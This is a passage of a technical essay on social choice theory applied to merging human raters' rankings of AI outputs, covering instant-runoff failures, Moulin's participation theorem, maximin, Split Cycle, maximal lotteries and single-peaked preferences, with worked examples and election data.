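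A developer who collects rankings in batches, or separately for each language, can't find the overall IRV winner from the batch winners. First-place totals aren't enough either, so the developer has to keep the complete rankings and count them together. With Borda, adding up the batch totals is enough. McCune and Wilson credit the mathematician H. Peyton Young with proving that scoring rules are essentially the only reasonable rules that satisfy reinforcement.

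### How often these failures happen

Researchers estimate the frequencies either by searching the ballots of real elections or by calculating them for randomly generated elections, usually under one of two standard models. Under *impartial culture*, each voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random, so large elections are nearly always close. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible set of totals for the six rankings is equally likely, so many elections are lopsided.

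Most of the figures below come from the two papers by McCune and Wilson. The real elections they studied are mainly American, with some from Scotland and the American Psychological Association. When an election had more than three candidates, they ran IRV until three remained.

| Question | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could adding identical ballots elect the candidate they rank last? | Impartial anonymous culture | 7.3% |
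| | Impartial culture | 15.8% |
| | 361 real elections | 3.3% (12) |
| Would some actual voters have done better by abstaining? | The same 361 elections | 0.6% (2) |
| Can the ballots be split into two pools that both elect the same loser? | Impartial anonymous culture | 24.9% |
| | 416 real elections | 24.8% (103) |
| Does such a split exist along precinct lines? | 304 American elections | 3.0% (9) |
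| Do two randomly drawn pools agree and their merger disagree? | A spatial model, at least 1,000 voters | about 0.02% |

The first two questions concern the same reversal, but adding ballots produces it six times as often as removing them. Researchers can add as many ballots as they need, with any ranking, but can remove only ballots that someone cast. Both changes are relevant to a rater pool, because a developer adds ballots when it recruits raters and removes them when it filters raters out.

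The number of added ballots needed varies widely. A 2022 school board election in Oakland with 26,432 voters needed 38, while the Minneapolis election with 7,899 voters needed at least 2,924.

The overall rate was 3.3%, but the vulnerable elections were concentrated among the 26 of 361 in which the IRV winner differed from the candidate with the most first places. Of those 26, 12 were vulnerable. As McCune and Wilson point out, advocates praise IRV for its ability to choose a more deserving winner than a first-place count would, but when it does so, it is often open to this reversal.

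The figures for reinforcement differ by a factor of more than a thousand because they measure different things. In a quarter of real elections, the ballots can be split in a way that produces the paradox, but the split may have to be very artificial. McCune and Wilson expect that splitting real ballots at random would give rates close to the 0.02% that Plassmann and Tideman found for randomly drawn pools. Splitting ballots by natural groups gives rates in between. In the Oakland election, one candidate won the two northernmost precincts and also won the rest of the district, but lost overall. By analogy, a developer who merges random batches runs little risk, at least if the batches are large. Merging batches from different countries or professions is riskier.

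McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, found no-show failures in 39 of 1,079 elections, or 3.6%. All but 30 of these elections filled several seats by STV, which can also fail in ways that single-winner IRV can't, so 3.6% is not a rate for IRV. One of the 30 single-winner elections had a no-show failure. McCune and Graham-Squire also cite a study that found a rate of 0.5% among American IRV elections that went beyond the first round.

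The Scottish single-winner case was a 2017 by-election in Perth. With three candidates left, Leitch had 1,883 ballots, Coates 1,762 and Barrett 1,733. Barrett was eliminated, and Coates beat Leitch by 2,381 to 2,227. If 151 voters who ranked Leitch first, Barrett second and Coates last had not voted, Leitch would have been eliminated instead, and Barrett would have beaten Coates by 2,202 to 1,858.

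The best-known American case is Alaska's special US House election in August 2022. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) reports 75,799 first-place votes for the Democrat Mary Peltola, 58,973 for the Republican Sarah Palin and 53,810 for Nick Begich, also a Republican. IRV eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by about three percentage points. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) notes.

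*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) shows that if 6,000 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had abstained, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. The contest has the same structure as the pool of seventeen raters, with Palin as A, Begich as B and Peltola as C. The paper calls this the first documented no-show paradox in an American ranked-choice election, and *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) also lists the paradox among the election's anomalies. Based on the ballot counts in McCune and Wilson's reinforcement paper, Begich would have won if anywhere from roughly 5,200 to 8,400 of these voters had abstained.

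The Alaska election also violates reinforcement. McCune and Wilson found hundreds of ways to divide the state's legislative districts into two groups that would each have elected Begich, although he had the fewest first-place votes statewide.

### Why these rates do not carry over to rater pools

None of these percentages is a good estimate for a small group of people ranking similar outputs. The most obvious difference is size, since the Scottish elections had between 661 and 14,207 voters. In Perth, 151 people with the same ranking would have had to stay away to change the result, which is unlikely to happen by chance. In the pool of seventeen, losing two raters is enough, and a single quality check could remove both.

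Small pools also produce far more ties. McCune and Wilson simulated elections with 3,901 voters under impartial culture, and at least two candidates tied in first-place votes in about 2.4% of them. With fifteen raters, ties occur about 27% of the time under the same model. The tie-break then often decides who is eliminated first, and adding or removing one rater can change the order of elimination. A small pool can occasionally help, however, because the range of added raters that would cause harm may be too narrow to contain a whole number.

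Contests between outputs may also be closer than elections, because outputs sampled from the same model may be almost equally good. Elections often have a clear favourite, and in 117 of the 361 elections one candidate had an outright majority, which rules out the reversal. As McCune and Wilson made their simulated contests closer, the share that allowed a reinforcement failure rose from about 25% to 96%, and it reached 100% under pure impartial culture. But if most raters agree on the best output, a pool may be safer than a typical election.

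The number of outputs also matters. Much of the evidence concerns the last three candidates, but a developer may compare ten outputs, which means many more eliminations that could happen in a different order. McCune and Graham-Squire cite a theoretical model in which the share of elections with a monotonicity failure approaches 100% as candidates are added. Rates of no-show failures were also very high in the one-dimensional simulations mentioned earlier when there were eight to ten alternatives.

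Finally, voters often leave candidates unranked, but a developer can require complete rankings. When McCune and Wilson filled in the partial ballots in proportion to the complete ones, the number of elections open to the reversal rose from 12 of 361 (3.3%) to 23 (6.4%). The higher rate is probably a better starting point for raters who rank everything, though it still comes from large electorates.

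A developer who has the rankings can test for reversals directly instead of relying on a rate from elections. With three outputs, the inequality above gives the exact number of additional raters that would cause a reversal. With more outputs, the developer can easily recount the ballots after adding or removing plausible groups of raters.

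## Why Condorcet rules cannot always satisfy participation

Unlike IRV, every Condorcet rule keeps B as the winner when the two ABC raters join the pool of fifteen, because B is the Condorcet winner before and after they join.

A Condorcet rule satisfies participation when the new raters share one ranking and the pool has a Condorcet winner both before and after they join. Suppose the winner changes from X to Y. A majority preferred X to Y before the new raters joined, and a majority prefers Y to X afterwards, so the new raters must prefer Y and are better off for having joined. The rule can therefore violate participation for such raters only if at least one of the two pools has no Condorcet winner, so that the rule must choose a winner in some other way.

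In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four outputs and enough raters, every single-winner rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one violates participation on some profile. His proof needed 25 raters. Hofbauer (2019), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, reports that Kardel lowered the number to 21 in 2014, and Brandt and colleagues then lowered it to 12. The number can't go lower, because they also found a Condorcet rule for four outputs that satisfies participation with up to 11 raters.

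### A proof that starts from ten raters

The simplest proof by Brandt and colleagues begins with this pool:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | ABDC |
| 3 | BDCA |
| 3 | CABD |
| 2 | DCAB |

The majorities form a cycle. A beats B 7 to 3, B beats D 8 to 2, D beats C 7 to 3, and C beats A 8 to 2. The other two pairs are tied. A Condorcet rule may pick any of the four here, so suppose it satisfies participation and picks A or B.

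Two raters with the ranking ABCD now join. If A was winning, it must still win, because it is their favourite. If B was winning, the new winner must be B or A. Either way, A or B wins in the pool of twelve.

If A wins and three raters with the ranking ACBD join, participation requires A, their favourite, to keep winning. Before they joined, C beat A by 8 to 4 and lost to B and D by 7 to 5 each. The new raters reduce C's lead over A to 8 to 7, but they also rank C above B and D, which turns both losses into 8 to 7 wins. C now beats every other candidate, so a Condorcet rule has to pick C.

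If B wins the pool of twelve, we instead add five raters with the ranking BACD. Participation requires B to keep winning, but A now beats B by 9 to 8, C by 9 to 8 and D by 12 to 5, so a Condorcet rule has to pick A.

The remaining case is that the rule picked C or D for the original ten raters. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves the profile unchanged, so the same argument works with the names swapped, starting with two DCBA raters. Whichever winner the rule picks for the original ten, someone eventually gets a worse winner by joining.

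This version only adds raters and needs up to 17 of them. Removing some as well reduces the number to 12. If a rater who ranks the current winner last leaves, that output must still win, since otherwise she would gain by leaving. So if A wins in the pool of twelve, it must still win after two raters with the ranking BDCA leave. If a rater with the ranking ACDB then joins, A must still win because she ranks it first. But C now beats every other output by 6 to 5, so a Condorcet rule must choose C.

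Suppose instead that B wins the pool of twelve. The two DCAB raters rank B last, so one of them can leave without changing the winner. Two CABD raters then leave. They rank only D below B, so the winner is now B or D. If B wins, two BADC raters join and make A the Condorcet winner, although B is their favourite. If D wins, one ABCD rater leaves and three DCBA raters join. D should still win, but B is now the Condorcet winner.

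Adding outputs to the original four does not remove the conflict. If every rater ranks the extra outputs below the original four, a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation can never select an extra output. With one rater, the rule picks her favourite, which is one of the four. If a later rater's joining changed the result from one of the four to an extra output, she would get a worse result by joining, which participation forbids.

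### How a computer found the bound

Brandt and colleagues found these arguments with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Each variable stood for a statement such as "A wins on this profile". The conditions were that every profile has one winner, that a Condorcet winner always wins, and that nobody does worse by joining.

Four outputs have 24 possible rankings, so even eight raters would require more than 400 billion variables. The researchers therefore first considered only rules that depend on the head-to-head margins. For 15 raters, this left about 50 million variables and 2 billion conditions, which the solver handled in 50 minutes. When the conditions conflicted, other software extracted a small conflicting subset that people could read as a proof. The first proof used only 10 of the 24 rankings, and a new search limited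 to those rankings showed that the result also holds for rules that use more than the margins.

When the conditions don't conflict, the solver's answer is a voting rule. For up to 11 raters, the rule is a table listing a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. It picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them and a Kemeny-Young winner in 98%.

### Harm in the middle of the ballot and at its ends

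Moulin's theorem covers any case where a rater gets a worse winner by joining, including a change from her second choice to her third. Holliday and Pacuit consider two narrower failures to be real faults: adding a ballot makes its first choice lose (a failure of positive involvement) or makes its last choice win (a failure of negative involvement). According to Hofbauer, Pérez showed in 2001 that most known Condorcet rules have both faults. Maximin has neither. *Young's rule*, which picks the output that can become the Condorcet winner by removing the fewest ballots, has only the first.

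Under maximin, adding a rater can't stop her favourite from winning or make her last choice win. Maximin picks the output whose worst head-to-head margin is highest. The new rater raises all of her favourite's margins by one, and no other output's worst margin can rise by more, so a favourite that was winning still wins. She also lowers all of her last choice's margins by one, and no other output's worst margin can fall by more, so her last choice can't overtake the winner. This still holds when there are ties, if maximin breaks them in a fixed order. With three outputs, a rater can get a worse result by taking part only if her favourite stops winning or her last choice starts to, so this also proves Moulin's result that maximin satisfies participation for three outputs.

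With four outputs, a rater who joins can change the winner from her second choice to her third. Take a smaller version of the cycle, with one rater at ABDC, two at BDCA, two at CABD and one at DCAB. B and C tie under maximin because each has a worst loss of 4 to 2. Suppose the tie-break picks B and an ABCD rater joins. B's loss to A grows to 5 to 2, while C's worst loss shrinks to 4 to 3, so C wins and the new rater gets her third choice instead of her second. If the tie-break picks C, adding a DCBA rater makes B win, which is again the new rater's third choice instead of her second. Maximin therefore fails participation with seven raters, however it breaks ties.

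Ranked pairs can do something worse. In one example with thirteen raters, four rank the options ADBC, four BACD, four CDBA and one ADCB. The rule first accepts the three strongest majorities, A over D, D over B and A over C, each by 9 to 4. It then skips the weaker majority for B over A (8 to 5) because A over D and D over B already place A above B, so A wins.

Two raters with the ranking ABCD now join. Their ballots strengthen the majorities for B over C and C over D to 10 to 5, and weaken the one for D over B to 9 to 6. Ranked pairs now skips D over B, which alone had kept B below A. It then accepts the remaining majority for B over A, by 8 to 7, and B wins, so adding two raters who ranked A first has made A lose. The Schulze method keeps A on this profile, but it has the same fault on other profiles.

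For a dataset such as OpenAssistant, whose developers merged rankings using ranked pairs, a fault like this matters more than a swap of middle places would. Two obvious candidates for a Condorcet rule without this fault are maximin and Holliday and Pacuit's *Split Cycle*. Split Cycle finds every majority cycle and discards the narrowest win in each, or all the narrowest if several are equal. The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated output is a winner. Split Cycle satisfies both positive and negative involvement.

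Split Cycle often settles a cycle, but it can leave several outputs undefeated. In the ten-rater pool, it discards the two 7-to-3 wins, which leaves both B and C. Maximin can choose an output that loses every head-to-head vote. Suppose three raters rank three outputs ABC, three rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. Four of these nine raters then rank a fourth output, D, first, and the other five rank it last. D loses to each of the others by 5 to 4, but A, B and C each lose one vote by 6 to 3, so maximin picks D.

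This trade-off seems unavoidable. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability* (2026) reports that no rule can satisfy all four properties in its title. The loser criterion bars a rule from choosing an option that loses every head-to-head vote, and resolvability requires, roughly, that ties be rare or easy to break. Maximin fails the loser criterion, Split Cycle fails resolvability, and ranked pairs and Schulze fail positive involvement.

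All of this assumes that raters rank outputs without ties. According to Hofbauer, Duddy proved in 2014 that every Condorcet rule has both strong faults when there are at least four outputs and ballots may contain ties. Many annotation interfaces let raters mark two outputs as equally good, so maximin's guarantee may not cover the data a developer collects.

Condorcet rules that name one winner have a related problem even when no raters join or leave. Hofbauer describes Dominik Peters's result that, with four or more outputs and a few dozen raters at most, some rater can get a winner she prefers by submitting her ranking in reverse.

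### Ways round the theorem

The easiest way to avoid participation failures is to compare only three outputs and use maximin, which works for any number of raters. But if a developer uses the same raters' ballots to cut ten outputs down to three, participation is guaranteed only in the final vote. A new rater could still change which three outputs reach that vote, and so get a winner they like less than if they hadn't voted.

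A small pool also helps, but only with the right rule. A Habermas Machine group of five choosing among four statements is well below the limit of 11 raters. Maximin with a suitable tie-break satisfies participation for up to six raters, but Kemeny-Young fails with as few as four, however it breaks ties. The look-up table works for up to 11 raters, but it would be hard to justify to participants because it gives no reason for choosing one statement over another. Brandt and colleagues' guarantees for small pools are limited to four outputs, so they don't cover the Habermas Machine's earlier round with 16 statements.

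It is also possible to ask for less than a Condorcet rule. Hofbauer describes a 1988 result by Holzman that replaces the simple majority with a larger share, $q$. An output qualifies if no rival is preferred to it by more than that share of raters, and the rule must choose a qualifying output if there is one. With $m$ outputs, where $m$ is at least four, this is compatible with participation only if

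$$q \geq \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

For four outputs, the threshold is three quarters. The Borda count already meets this weaker standard. Each rater who prefers Y to X gives Y at least one point more than X, and each of the others gives X at most three points more than Y. If over three quarters prefer Y, then Y has the higher total and X can't win. A requirement weak enough to allow participation therefore no longer rules out Borda, which removes most of the reason for wanting a Condorcet rule.

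The theorem also doesn't apply when the raters' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the outputs lie on one shared axis and, on each side of her favourite, each rater likes outputs less the farther they are from it. The cycles used in the proof can't arise in this case.

### Sets of winners

Most Condorcet rules can return several tied winners, and the theorem assumes a tie-breaking step that picks one. If a rule may return a set of winners instead, whether it satisfies participation depends on how raters compare sets.

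Optimistic raters judge a set of outputs by the best one in it. For them, Brandt and colleagues show that some Condorcet rule for four outputs satisfies participation with up to 16 raters, but none does with 17. For pessimists, who judge a set by its worst output, they put the limit at 13 raters, though Hofbauer, citing a 2017 version of their work, gives 12. Letting a rule choose a set of outputs instead of a single one therefore raises the limit by only a few raters.

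Participation is much easier to satisfy if raters are more cautious about preferring one set of outputs to another. For example, a rater might prefer one set to another only if everything in the first is at least as good as everything in the second. Hofbauer cites a rule that satisfies participation for pools of any size under this assumption. The rule returns every output that loses no head-to-head vote. If there are none, it returns the *top cycle*, the smallest group whose members all beat every output outside it.

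On the ten-rater profile, that rule returns all four outputs. Participation holds largely because a cautious rater can't judge whether most changes to such a large set are good or bad. A developer who needs one output must still choose among them, either by breaking ties in a fixed order or by drawing lots. With a fixed order, the rule again selects a single winner, so Moulin's theorem applies.

### Maximal lotteries

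A *lottery* gives each output a probability of being chosen. For two outputs $x$ and $y$, let $M_{xy}$ be the number of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. If one output is drawn from lottery $p$ and another from lottery $q$, the first beats the second by an average margin of

$$p^{\mathsf T} M q = \sum_{x,y} p_x M_{xy} q_y.$$

A *maximal lottery* is a lottery $p$ whose expected margin against every lottery $q$ is at least zero. It is the safest strategy in a game where two players each name an output and the player whose output has more support wins the margin from the other. A maximal lottery always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it puts all the probability on that output.

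Hofbauer gives an example in which two raters rank three outputs ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 4 to 2, so the maximal lottery gives each output a probability of 1/3. If another ABC rater joins, A beats B and B beats C by 5 to 2, but C beats A by only 4 to 3. The probabilities become 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C.

The newcomer's favourite, A, and her last choice, C, have both become more likely. Whether she is better off depends on how much she likes B. If A is worth 1 to her, C is worth 0 and B is worth $u$, her expected value changes from $(1+u)/3$ to $(3+u)/7$. She gains if $u$ is below one half and loses if it is above.

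Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, distinguishes three degrees of participation that Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer introduced for lotteries. All three compare lotteries by *stochastic dominance*, under which one lottery is at least as good as another for a rater if its expected value is at least as high on every scale of values that fits her ranking. Ordinary participation requires that staying away never give her a strictly better lottery than joining. Strong participation requires that joining always give her a lottery at least as good as the one she gets by staying away. Very strong participation also requires that joining give her a strictly better lottery whenever one is possible.

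Maximal lotteries meet the ordinary standard but not the strong one, as the example shows. Brandt and colleagues prove that no Condorcet rule can meet the strong standard with four or more outputs and 12 or more raters. A Borda count that breaks ties at random does meet it. An even simpler method, which draws one rater at random and picks her favourite, meets the very strong standard. Joining always raises the chance that a rater's own favourite is picked, but the method can fail to pick the Condorcet winner. In the original pool of fifteen, it would pick B only a third of the time.

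Maximal lotteries also satisfy participation in another sense. If one output is drawn from the lottery with the newcomer and one from the lottery without her, she is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the example, she prefers the first a third of the time and the second a third of the time, and the two are the same output in the remaining third.

Hofbauer proves that this always holds. Let $p$ be the lottery with the newcomers and $p'$ the one without them. Each lottery is maximal in its own pool, so on average $p$ does at least as well as $p'$ in the enlarged pool, and $p'$ does at least as well as $p$ in the original pool. The pools differ only in the newcomers' ballots, so on balance the newcomers must favour $p$ or be indifferent. A single newcomer is therefore no worse off for joining, and in a group at least one member is no worse off, so the members can't all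 gain by staying away.

This measure counts only how often one draw beats the other, not how much a rater minds getting C instead of B. A rater who cares about that difference can still regret joining, as the example shows for $u$ above one half. A single ballot also cut B's chance from 33% to 14%, and repeating the draw can produce a different winner even when the pool stays the same. This instability would be awkward for a developer choosing one model to deploy. A lottery is better suited to choosing a language model's responses, because the model already samples them at random.

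Recent work on preference training proposes maximal lotteries mainly as a way to handle cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that maximal lotteries are particularly well suited to aligning language models, partly because they need only pairwise comparisons and assume little about raters' preferences. If one response beats all the others, the model should always give it, and if a few responses are in contention, it should vary between them.

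*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a training method that applies the same idea to whole models. It looks for a model whose responses do at least as well, on average, as those of any alternative model in direct comparison. But Hofbauer's proof assumes the exact lottery and complete margins. A trained model only approximates that lottery, usually from comparisons that cover a small share of the possible pairs, so a new rater's judgments could still move it in a direction she dislikes.

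## What single-peaked preferences guarantee, and for which rules

Moulin's theorem depends on majority cycles, which can't arise when raters' preferences are single-peaked. The fifteen raters rank a terse output (A), a medium one (B) and a long one (C). Preferences over three outputs ordered by length are single-peaked if no rater ranks the middle one last, and none of the fifteen does.

When raters share an axis like this, many Condorcet rules satisfy participation for any number of raters and outputs. IRV still doesn't, and it can fail very often when there are many outputs.

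### The median rater's favourite

The economist Duncan Black published the key result in 1948. If an odd number of raters are ordered by where their favourites lie on the axis, the middle rater's favourite is the Condorcet winner.

To see why, call that favourite $m$ and compare it with any output to its left. The middle rater and everyone to her right have their favourites at $m$ or farther right. They are more than half the pool, and they all prefer $m$, because it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the other output. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers the outputs to the right of $m$.

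In the pool of fifteen, four raters favour A, five favour B and six favour C. The median rater along the axis, the eighth, favours B, so B is the Condorcet winner. A developer who knows the axis can therefore find the Condorcet winner from first places alone.

If the number of raters is even, two raters share the middle of the line. If they have the same favourite, it is the Condorcet winner. If they have different favourites, those two outputs tie with each other, and neither they nor any output between them loses a head-to-head vote. Every output outside that range loses at least one. An output that loses none is a *weak Condorcet winner*, so a single-peaked profile always has at least one. For example, if three CBA raters join the fifteen, the ninth rater in line favours B and the tenth favours C. B and C then tie at 9 to 9, and both beat A.

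None of this guarantees that the winner stays the same when raters are removed. If a quality filter removes the four ABC raters, the median rater's top choice changes from B to C, and C wins by 6 to 5. This change is in the expected direction, because the removed raters rank C last and their ballots had kept it from winning.

### Why nobody gains by leaving

Suppose a rule always picks a weak Condorcet winner when there is one, and let $a$ be its choice on a single-peaked profile. Write $N(a \succ b)$ for the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Since $a$ loses to nothing,

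$$N(a \succ b) \geq N(b \succ a)$$

for every other output $b$. Now suppose that a group of raters leaves, all of whom prefer $b$ to $a$. The left side stays the same and the right side falls, so $a$ beats $b$ outright in the smaller pool. The rule can't pick $b$ there, because $b$ now loses a head-to-head vote and some other output doesn't. So no group can get an output that all its members prefer to $a$ by leaving.

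The members of the group can have different rankings, as long as they agree about $a$ and $b$, so the guarantee includes the group version of participation. The guarantee also holds however the rule chooses among several weak Condorcet winners, even if it chooses inconsistently from one pool to the next.

Most of the Condorcet rules discussed so far meet the condition. Under maximin, a weak Condorcet winner's worst margin is at least zero, while any output that loses a vote has a negative worst margin. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny-Young override a majority only to resolve a cycle, and single-peaked preferences don't produce cycles. If some outputs formed a cycle, each would lose to another in the cycle. But the raters' preferences over just those outputs would still be single-peaked, so by Black's result at least one would lose to none of the others. All three rules therefore keep every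 majority, and an output that loses a vote can't come first.

Some elimination rules qualify too. One is *Coombs' method*, which is among the 13 rules that Brandt, Matthäus and Saile (2022) examine in *Minimal voting paradoxes*. Unlike IRV, it eliminates the output with the most last places, and it stops as soon as one output has a majority of first places. On a shared axis, only the two end outputs can come last on a ballot, so an output between them cannot be eliminated. If the median rater's favourite is at one end of the remaining outputs, a majority ranks it first, so it wins. In the pool of seventeen where IRV chose C, Coombs' method eliminates A, which has ten last places to C's seven, and B then beats C by 11 to 6.

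In *Scoring Run-off Rules, Single-peaked Preferences and Paradoxes of Variable Electorate*, Kamwa, Merlin and Top (2021) prove that any run-off rule based on points for ballot positions is immune to no-show paradoxes on single-peaked profiles if it always elects the Condorcet winner on those profiles.

### Leaving is safer than joining

When raters are removed, the remaining ballots are still single-peaked on the same axis. The guarantee covers added raters only if their ballots are also single-peaked on that axis.

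*Black's rule*, also named after Duncan Black, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the output with the highest Borda total. Under this rule, raters whose rankings aren't single-peaked can get a worse result by joining. Suppose four raters rank three outputs BAC and five rank them CBA. These rankings fit the axis from A to C, and C wins because it beats both rivals by 5 to 4. Two raters with the ranking ACB then join. Their ranking doesn't fit the axis because it puts the middle output last, and adding it creates a cycle: A beats C by 6 to 5, C beats B by 7 to 4, and B beats A by 9 to 2. Black's rule therefore picks the Borda winner, B, which has 13 points to 12 for C and 8 for A. By joining, the two raters changed the winner from C, their second choice, to B, their last.

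A developer who has checked that the existing raters share an axis therefore knows more about the effect of removing raters than about the effect of adding them. New raters from the same source will probably resemble the old ones, but one batch from elsewhere could introduce the missing rankings.

Felsenthal and Nurmi (2019), in *The no-show paradox under a restricted domain*, show why a shared axis gives a stronger guarantee than a Condorcet winner in the original pool. They considered only profiles in which the voting rule elects a Condorcet winner. Under eight of the ten Condorcet rules they examined, a group with identical rankings can still do better by abstaining in some of these profiles. A departure can leave the smaller pool with a cycle, and the rule then has to choose a winner in some other way. If the raters share an axis, removing some of them cannot create a cycle.

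### Preferences that cross only once

The same guarantee holds for *single-crossing* preferences, which are defined by an ordering of the raters instead of the outputs. Preferences are single-crossing if the raters can be lined up so that, for every pair of outputs, the preference between them switches at most once along the line.

Suppose the medium-length output B contains a mistake. Going from raters who like short answers to raters who like long ones, the rankings might be ABC, ACB, CAB and CBA. Each pair of outputs switches order exactly once along this line, so the preferences are single-crossing. They aren't single-peaked on any axis, because that would require the middle output never to be ranked last, and each of the three outputs is last in at least one ranking.

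With an odd number of raters, the ranking of the rater in the middle of the line is the majority ranking, and her favourite is the Condorcet winner. This is because, for any two outputs, everyone on at least one side of her shares her preference, and with her they make up more than half of the raters. With an even number, the favourites of the two middle raters are weak Condorcet winners.

Farhad Mohsin uses this in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* to extend the participation result to single-crossing profiles. The same proof works because removing raters doesn't change the order of those who remain. Added raters again have to fit, which here means they can be placed somewhere in the order of raters so that the profile stays single-crossing.

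### A tie in the middle

Mohsin states both results for any Condorcet rule, but the proof also assumes that the rule picks a weak Condorcet winner when there is no strict one, which Black's rule doesn't always do.

The following example is a hand-worked check, not a published result. Six outputs lie on an axis in the order W3, W2, W1, Z, X, Y, and ten raters rank them as follows.

| Raters | Ranking, best to worst |
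|---|---|
| 4 | Z, W1, W2, W3, X, Y |
| 1 | X, Y, Z, W1, W2, W3 |
| 5 | Y, X, Z, W1, W2, W3 |

Every ballot is single-peaked on the axis. The fifth rater in line favours X and the sixth favours Y, so these two tie at 5 to 5. Each beats all the remaining outputs by 6 to 4, which makes them the only weak Condorcet winners. No output is a strict Condorcet winner, so Black's rule counts Borda points. Z wins with 38 points, although it loses head to head against both X and Y, which get 29 each. W1 gets 28.

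If one of the five raters who rank Y first leaves, X beats Y and every other option by 5 to 4, so Black's rule picks X. The rater who left prefers X to Z, so she gets a better winner by leaving.

Borda ranks Z above X because of the three W outputs. The four raters who like Z best put all three between Z and X, so each gives Z four more points than X. The other six prefer X to Z, but only by one or two points each.

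The profile is also single-crossing if the raters are ordered as in the table, so it is a counterexample to both results as Mohsin states them. It does not contradict the versions restricted to rules that pick a weak Condorcet winner. Black's rule would be one of those rules if it used Borda points only to choose among the weak Condorcet winners, which here are X and Y.

Failures of this kind are probably rare. Mohsin reports that earlier simulations with single-peaked profiles found none for Black's rule. The failures also require a tie, so every Condorcet rule is safe on a shared axis if the number of raters is odd both before and after the change. Removing a single rater always means one of the two pools is even, so a developer who wants the full guarantee should check how the rule handles ties.

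### Instant-runoff voting on a shared axis

The seventeen-rater pool in which IRV picks C is single-peaked, and the conditions McCune and Wilson derive for that reversal do not require any rater whose ranking isn't single-peaked. B is the median rater's favourite, but it lies between two rivals that each take first-place rankings from raters on one side, so IRV can eliminate it early.

This can happen in more ways when there are more outputs. Mohsin analyses a case with five outputs in which raters at one end of the axis do better by abstaining. In his model, raters are spread evenly along a line and rank the outputs by distance, so each output is ranked first by the raters closest to it. When IRV eliminates an output, the votes of its raters go to the nearest remaining outputs on either side.

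Suppose 100 raters are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, with A at 10, B at 36, C at 50, D at 78 and E at 96. The table shows the count with all 100 raters and without the four leftmost.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, round 1 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 13 | E |
| Round 2 | 23 | 20 | 21 | 36 | – | B |
| Round 3 | 30 | – | 34 | 36 | – | A |
| Final | – | – | 64 | 36 | – | C wins |
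| Without four, round 1 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 13 | E |
| Round 2 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 36 | – | A |
| Round 3 | – | 39 | 21 | 36 | – | C |
| Final | – | 53 | – | 43 | – | B wins |

The four raters all have the ranking ABCDE. When they vote, A stays ahead of B, so IRV eliminates B, and C receives enough of B's ballots to avoid elimination. When they don't vote, IRV eliminates A before B. All of A's ballots then pass to B, which now has far more than C, and IRV eliminates C. By not voting, the four raters change the winner from C, their third choice, to B, their second.

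They have also done it while widening C's head-to-head lead over B, from 57–43 in the full pool to 57–39 without the four. Any rule that picks the Condorcet winner chooses C both times.

Mohsin states the general condition with the line scaled from 0 to 1. Write $a_1$ to $a_5$ for the positions of the five outputs and $\ell$ for the share of raters who leave from the left end, where $\ell$ is at most $a_1$. The third output must first win a final against the fourth, and the fourth must be ahead of the third on its own first places or overtake it once the fifth goes out. The departure then makes the second output win if

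$$\frac{a_3-a_2}{2} \geq a_1-\ell, \qquad a_2-\ell \geq \frac{a_4-a_3}{2}, \qquad a_2+a_4 \geq 1+\ell.$$

The inequalities ensure, in order, that the first output is eliminated before the second, that the second then has at least as many ballots as the third, and that the second beats the fourth in the final. In the example, this happens when four to thirteen raters leave, although the condition does not cover eleven to thirteen. When fourteen leave, B and D tie in the final.

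### A disputed claim of immunity

In that example, IRV elects the Condorcet winner in the full pool, yet four raters with identical rankings gain by leaving. This contradicts Felsenthal and Nurmi, who concluded that IRV is immune to the no-show paradox whenever it elects a Condorcet winner, and repeated this in the 2019 book chapter *The (In)Vulnerability of 20 Voting Procedures to the No-Show Paradox*. If they were right, IRV would be immune to the paradox when raters share an axis, at least when it elects the median rater's favourite.

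Their argument resembles the valid proof for Condorcet rules. Suppose X wins and a group that prefers Z to X leaves. A majority preferred X to Z before, and none of that majority has left, so X still beats Z head-to-head. They infer that Z can't win. But a majority over Z helps X only if the two meet in the final round, and IRV may eliminate X earlier. *Minimal voting paradoxes* identifies this mistake and explains that the order of elimination can change so that an output benefits even though it has fallen further behind the original winner. The paper gives a counterexample and also refutes their similar claim about Bucklin's method.

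The counterexample doesn't need a large pool. The following sixteen raters share the axis ABCD, and IRV never has to break a tie.

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABCD |
| 3 | BCAD |
| 3 | CBAD |
| 1 | CDBA |
| 5 | DCBA |

C is the Condorcet winner and also wins under IRV, which eliminates B, then A, before C beats D by 11 to 5. If two of the ABCD raters leave, IRV eliminates A first, which raises B to 5 ballots against 4 for C. IRV then eliminates C, and B beats D by 8 to 6, so by leaving, the two raters get a winner they prefer to C.

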